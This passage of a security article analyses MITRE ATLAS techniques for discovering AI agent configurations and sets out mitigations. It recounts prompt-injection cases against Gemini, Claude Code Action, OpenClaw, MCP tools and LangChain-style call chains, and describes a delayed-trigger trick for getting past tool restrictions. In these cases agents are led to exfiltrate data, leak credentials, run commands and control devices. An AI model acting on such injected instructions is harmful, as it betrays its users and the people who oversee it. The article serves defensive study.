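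In a case involving the AI agent ClawdBot (CS0048), the system prompt was among the less serious losses. A researcher got into control panels exposed to the internet and found credentials for several services stored as plain text. The researcher then asked the agent to display the file containing its system prompt, and it did. Soon afterwards, the agent ran a command for the researcher with full administrator rights. The later steps don't appear to depend on anything in the prompt, and keeping it secret would not have protected the credentials.

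MITRE's advice is still worth following, because withholding a prompt takes little effort and can make attackers work harder. The Copilot researchers had to probe the system for the kind of details that OpenClaw's developers had published, although neither case shows how long this took. OWASP itself describes a scenario in which an attacker extracts a prompt, then uses prompt injection to get around its rules and run code. A company may also want to keep its prompt from competitors, whatever the effect on security.

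MITRE and OWASP agree on more than their main advice suggests. MITRE also tells developers to remove secrets from prompts, and OWASP recommends an independent system to check the model's output. The main risk in following MITRE's advice on secrecy is that developers may rely on secrecy and neglect the controls outside the model.

Publishing a prompt avoids that risk, because the developer has to assume that attackers have read it. It also lets users and outside researchers check what instructions a product is running on. However, attackers may get the exact markers and keywords without probing for them. The developer could still block outside text that imitates the markers. For false RAG entries, MITRE recommends checking retrieved documents and blocking any false entries nested inside them. This can work even if the attacker knows how the application formats its input.

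## What does an AI agent's configuration reveal to an attacker?

In the remaining Discovery technique, Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084), the attacker learns how an AI agent is set up. The configuration determines which data the agent can read, which tools it can use and what triggers it. An attacker who knows these details can choose where to plant a prompt injection, what to have the agent fetch and how to get the results out.

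### Reading the configuration or asking for it

According to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, attackers can get this information by opening the agent's configuration files or the dashboard where its owner manages it, or by asking the agent which tools it has.

The configuration file lists the tools as the owner set them up, so reading it is more reliable than asking the agent, which may leave out a tool or make one up. But the attacker usually needs access to the victim's computer or account to read the file. An attacker who can also edit it can change the configuration (T0081), for example by switching off a setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions.

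Asking an agent about its configuration takes only a conversation, so attackers can try it on any agent that talks to the public. Attackers' questions are also hard to spot in the logs, since new users ask the same things for innocent reasons.

### Data sources, tools and triggers

Suppose a company's agent reads every email sent to a support address, looks up the sender in a customer database and writes a reply. An attacker could use each of the first three sub-techniques of T0084 to learn about a different part of this setup.

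Embedded Knowledge (T0084.000) means finding out which data sources the agent can reach. An attacker who learns that the agent can read customer records, for example, knows what to ask for at the Collection stage (T0085). According to MITRE, agents can access data that their users can't open directly, so an attacker may get more from the agent than from an employee's stolen account. An agent that searches internal documents may also find passwords left in them (T0082).

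Tool Definitions (T0084.001) covers what the agent can do. The support agent can send email, so the attacker could try to make it email the records to an outside address. ATLAS calls this Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) and grades it Realized. In one real incident (CS0053), an attacker published a copy of a tool that lets agents send email through the Postmark service. After companies had adopted the copy, the attacker released a new version that secretly copied every message to the attacker's address. The attacker did not need to discover which agents could send email, because the victims had installed the tool for that purpose.

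Activation Triggers (T0084.002) are the keywords or events that start an agent. If every email to the support address starts the agent, an outsider can deliver a prompt injection without having an account or waiting for an employee to open anything. An attacker who doesn't know whether an agent handles the address can send a few emails and study the replies. ATLAS classifies this probing as Reconnaissance (T0006), along with scanning for public chat agents. It also mentions a tool that looks for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

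### One attack for each connected service

In a case involving Google's Gemini assistant (CS0063), researchers identified the tools and services Gemini could use, then wrote instructions tailored to those tools and services. They put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. When the victim asked Gemini to summarise their events or emails, the instructions became part of its input.

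| Connected service | What the instructions made Gemini do |
|---|---|
| Google Calendar | Delete an event |
| Google Home | Control connected windows, a boiler or lights |
| Android Utilities | Open the researchers' website, which revealed the device's IP address and so its approximate location |
| Android Utilities and Zoom | Stream video without the victim's permission |
| Calendar or Gmail, and Android Utilities | Put event titles or email subjects into a web address and open it, which sent them to the researchers' server |

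Stealing the event titles and email subjects required two tools, one to read the data and another to open a web address. Each is ordinary on its own, so a company that reviewed its agent's tools one at a time might approve both. An attacker with the full list of tools can look for combinations like this.

### Comparing the tools of Claude Code Action

In the case on Claude Code Action (CS0067), the researchers studied the software's code and compared how each tool ran. Commands that the agent ran through Bash, a standard command-line program, could run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with sensitive settings removed, but the built-in tool for reading files worked outside that sandbox. MITRE labels this comparison Tool Definitions, although asking the agent to list its tools would probably not have revealed the difference.

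The researchers also found that GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments could start the agent, which would fetch the associated text into the model's input. They therefore knew which tool to target and where to put the prompt injection. In a lab workflow, the injection led the agent to disclose an API key, a credential for using a paid service.

### Call chains

In Call Chains (T0084.003), the attacker searches the program around the model for a sequence of function calls that starts with text from a user or a model and ends with a function that runs that text as code. The attacker may then use a prompt injection to get the model to write harmful code, which the program runs. This is a form of remote code execution, and it can give the attacker control of the server.

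Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for such chains in 11 frameworks, which are toolkits for building applications on language models. In one example, from LangChain, a developer can create an agent that answers questions about a table of data. The agent puts the user's question in a prompt template and sends it to the model, which writes Python code to answer it. The agent then passes that code to a Python function that executes it.

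The researchers' program, LLMSmith, analysed each framework's source code without running it. It looked for paths from the functions that app developers use to functions that execute code, and found 51 in about 20 seconds. About seven of the 51 (13.7%) were false positives. The study reports 20 vulnerabilities in all, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

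Liu and colleagues then searched code repositories and app markets for applications likely to use the vulnerable functions. They tested 51 and successfully attacked 17, running code on 16 and injecting database commands into the other. Because they had picked likely targets, the one-in-three success rate can't be applied to all such applications. The study dates from the time of GPT-3.5, and newer models may respond differently to the same prompts. But the flaw is in the program, which runs whatever code the model returns.

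The study fits awkwardly under T0084 because MITRE defines the sub-technique as extracting call chains from agent configurations, while the researchers worked from source code. Restricting access to an agent's configuration file would not hide a call chain in a framework that anyone can download.

Later work has found many more flaws in this kind of software. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, with about half of the vulnerabilities in the application layer. It also covers 63,243 publicly deployed applications affected by remotely exploitable flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in systems that include language models to test how well AI tools can repair them, and examines why AI agents' repairs fail. These counts cover much more than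 call chains and may overlap, so they don't show whether the flaws Liu and colleagues described have become more common.

In a newer case (CS0062), researchers chatted with an agent built on Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework. They got the model to pass a crafted value to a search tool, and the framework evaluated the value as Python code.

Defenders may have trouble finding such chains with their usual tools. Code scanners follow untrusted data through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous function. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), the established scanners CodeQL and Semgrep stop tracking the data when it passes through a language model, because they don't treat the model's output as untrusted. The paper gives a total of 512 reported vulnerabilities for OpenClaw but doesn't show how many involve a path through the model.

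### When the tool list is already public

Many agents' tools are publicly known. Google advertises Gemini's connections to its other products, and anyone can read OpenClaw's code. An attacker can also practise on a product through their own account. In one case (CS0066), researchers used ChatGPT's connection to a victim's email to collect messages and contacts, and MITRE records no Discovery step for it.

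In *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, OpenClaw's threat model describes an attacker who asks the agent what tools it has. It rates the remaining risk as low because the tools are "generally documented". It lists no specific defence but suggests considering controls on which tools are visible.

This is reasonable for the list of tools that comes with the software. But documentation describes what a product can do, and a particular user may have switched on only some of its tools or added others. To learn whether someone's agent can read their work email, an attacker has to check that user's configuration or ask the agent. The rating also applies only to learning about the tools. An attack that uses them can be far more serious, as when a web page led OpenClaw to run an installation script (CS0051).

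The threat model also classifies tool discovery inconsistently, placing it under the Discovery tactic but assigning it to AI Model Inference API Access (T0040), which ATLAS places under AI Model Access. T0084.001 is a much closer match because it describes what an attacker learns by questioning the model, whereas T0040 describes the access that makes questioning possible. MITRE's text for T0084 gives almost the same question as an example.

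OpenClaw also uses T0040 for a second threat, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from a conversation. It rates this threat medium, a different severity from the first. Anyone searching threat models for T0084 would miss OpenClaw's entry on tools. Someone who looked up T0040 in ATLAS would find advice on controlling and logging access to the model, but not the advice about agent configurations.

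### Credentials and public configuration files

Knowing an agent's tools helps an attacker only if they can get the agent to use them. But if the configuration contains a password or key, the attacker can log in to the connected service directly, bypassing any limits on what the agent may do. ATLAS lists this as a separate technique, *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* (T0083), which explains that developers often keep keys in poorly protected places for convenience, although secure storage exists.

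Sometimes an attacker can get the agent to fetch the credentials, without breaking into the user's computer. In case CS0054, researchers ran a server that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They hid instructions in the description of one tool. When a user's agent called the tool, it followed the instructions, read the user's login keys and a configuration file that often holds credentials for other tool servers, and sent the contents to the researchers' server.

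An attacker may also find publicly available configuration files. In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for acquiring them, AI Agent Configuration (T0002.002), under Resource Development. It covers system prompts, tool settings, deployment settings and "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. ATLAS separately classifies studying the agent's tools in a file (T0084) and taking any keys from it (T0083).

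The label for the later Discovery step depends on what the attacker looks for. The OpenClaw researchers acquired configuration files under T0002.002, but their Discovery steps come under T0069 because they were looking for OpenClaw's input markers. What a file reveals also depends on whose it is. A project's public default file describes a typical installation, while a file that a company has published by accident describes that company's own agent and may contain working credentials.

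### Limiting disclosure and limiting the agent

MITRE links only one mitigation to T0084, limiting what the organisation makes public (M0000). It advises against publishing sensitive tool definitions, the events and keywords that start an agent, or details of its call chains. It links no mitigation to Embedded Knowledge or to T0083, although its description of T0083 mentions password managers for software and encrypted storage.

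Keeping a configuration out of public view does little to stop the two routes MITRE describes: an intruder opening the dashboard, or a stranger asking the agent about its tools. The access controls and reply filters that MITRE recommends for T0069 could help with both, since they also cover tool definitions and tool names.

Other mitigations limit what an attacker can do with the information. MITRE recommends these against the misuse of an agent's tools:

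- Restrict the permissions of the agent (M0026).
- Give an agent only the permissions of the user it works for (M0027), and apply similar limits to each tool (M0028).
- Ask the user to confirm before the agent uses a tool (M0029).
- Stop the agent from using tools automatically when its input includes untrusted data (M0030).

Such limits can work even if the attacker has read the whole configuration. Suppose the software around the support agent lets it open only the record of the customer who wrote in, and send replies only to the address in that record. An attacker could still use a prompt injection to ask for every customer's details, but the agent would have no way to fetch or send them. If the attacker forged another customer's address, the reply would go to that customer.

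Concentrating on the agent's actions is also practical, because a limit on tools could have interrupted any of the five cases compared here, however the attackers had prepared. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied OpenClaw incidents to find what it calls chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on. The cases on Gemini, Claude Code Action, Semantic Kernel, OpenClaw's installation script and the applications that Liu and colleagues attacked can be compared in the same way. All five include a prompt injection and the use of a tool. Only four include Discovery, and the researchers got their information in different ways, from published code to direct probing.

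Giving Gemini only its user's permissions would not have prevented the attacks on the calendar or the boiler, because the user was allowed to control both. Asking the user to confirm could have helped, but only if the user confirmed outside the conversation, because the injected text in the OpenClaw case faked the user's approval.

The Gemini researchers also found a way around restrictions on untrusted data. They instructed Gemini to wait before acting until the victim's next message, such as a thank-you, when the restrictions from the earlier turn no longer applied. To prevent this, the software would have to keep restricting the tools as long as the untrusted text remains in the conversation.
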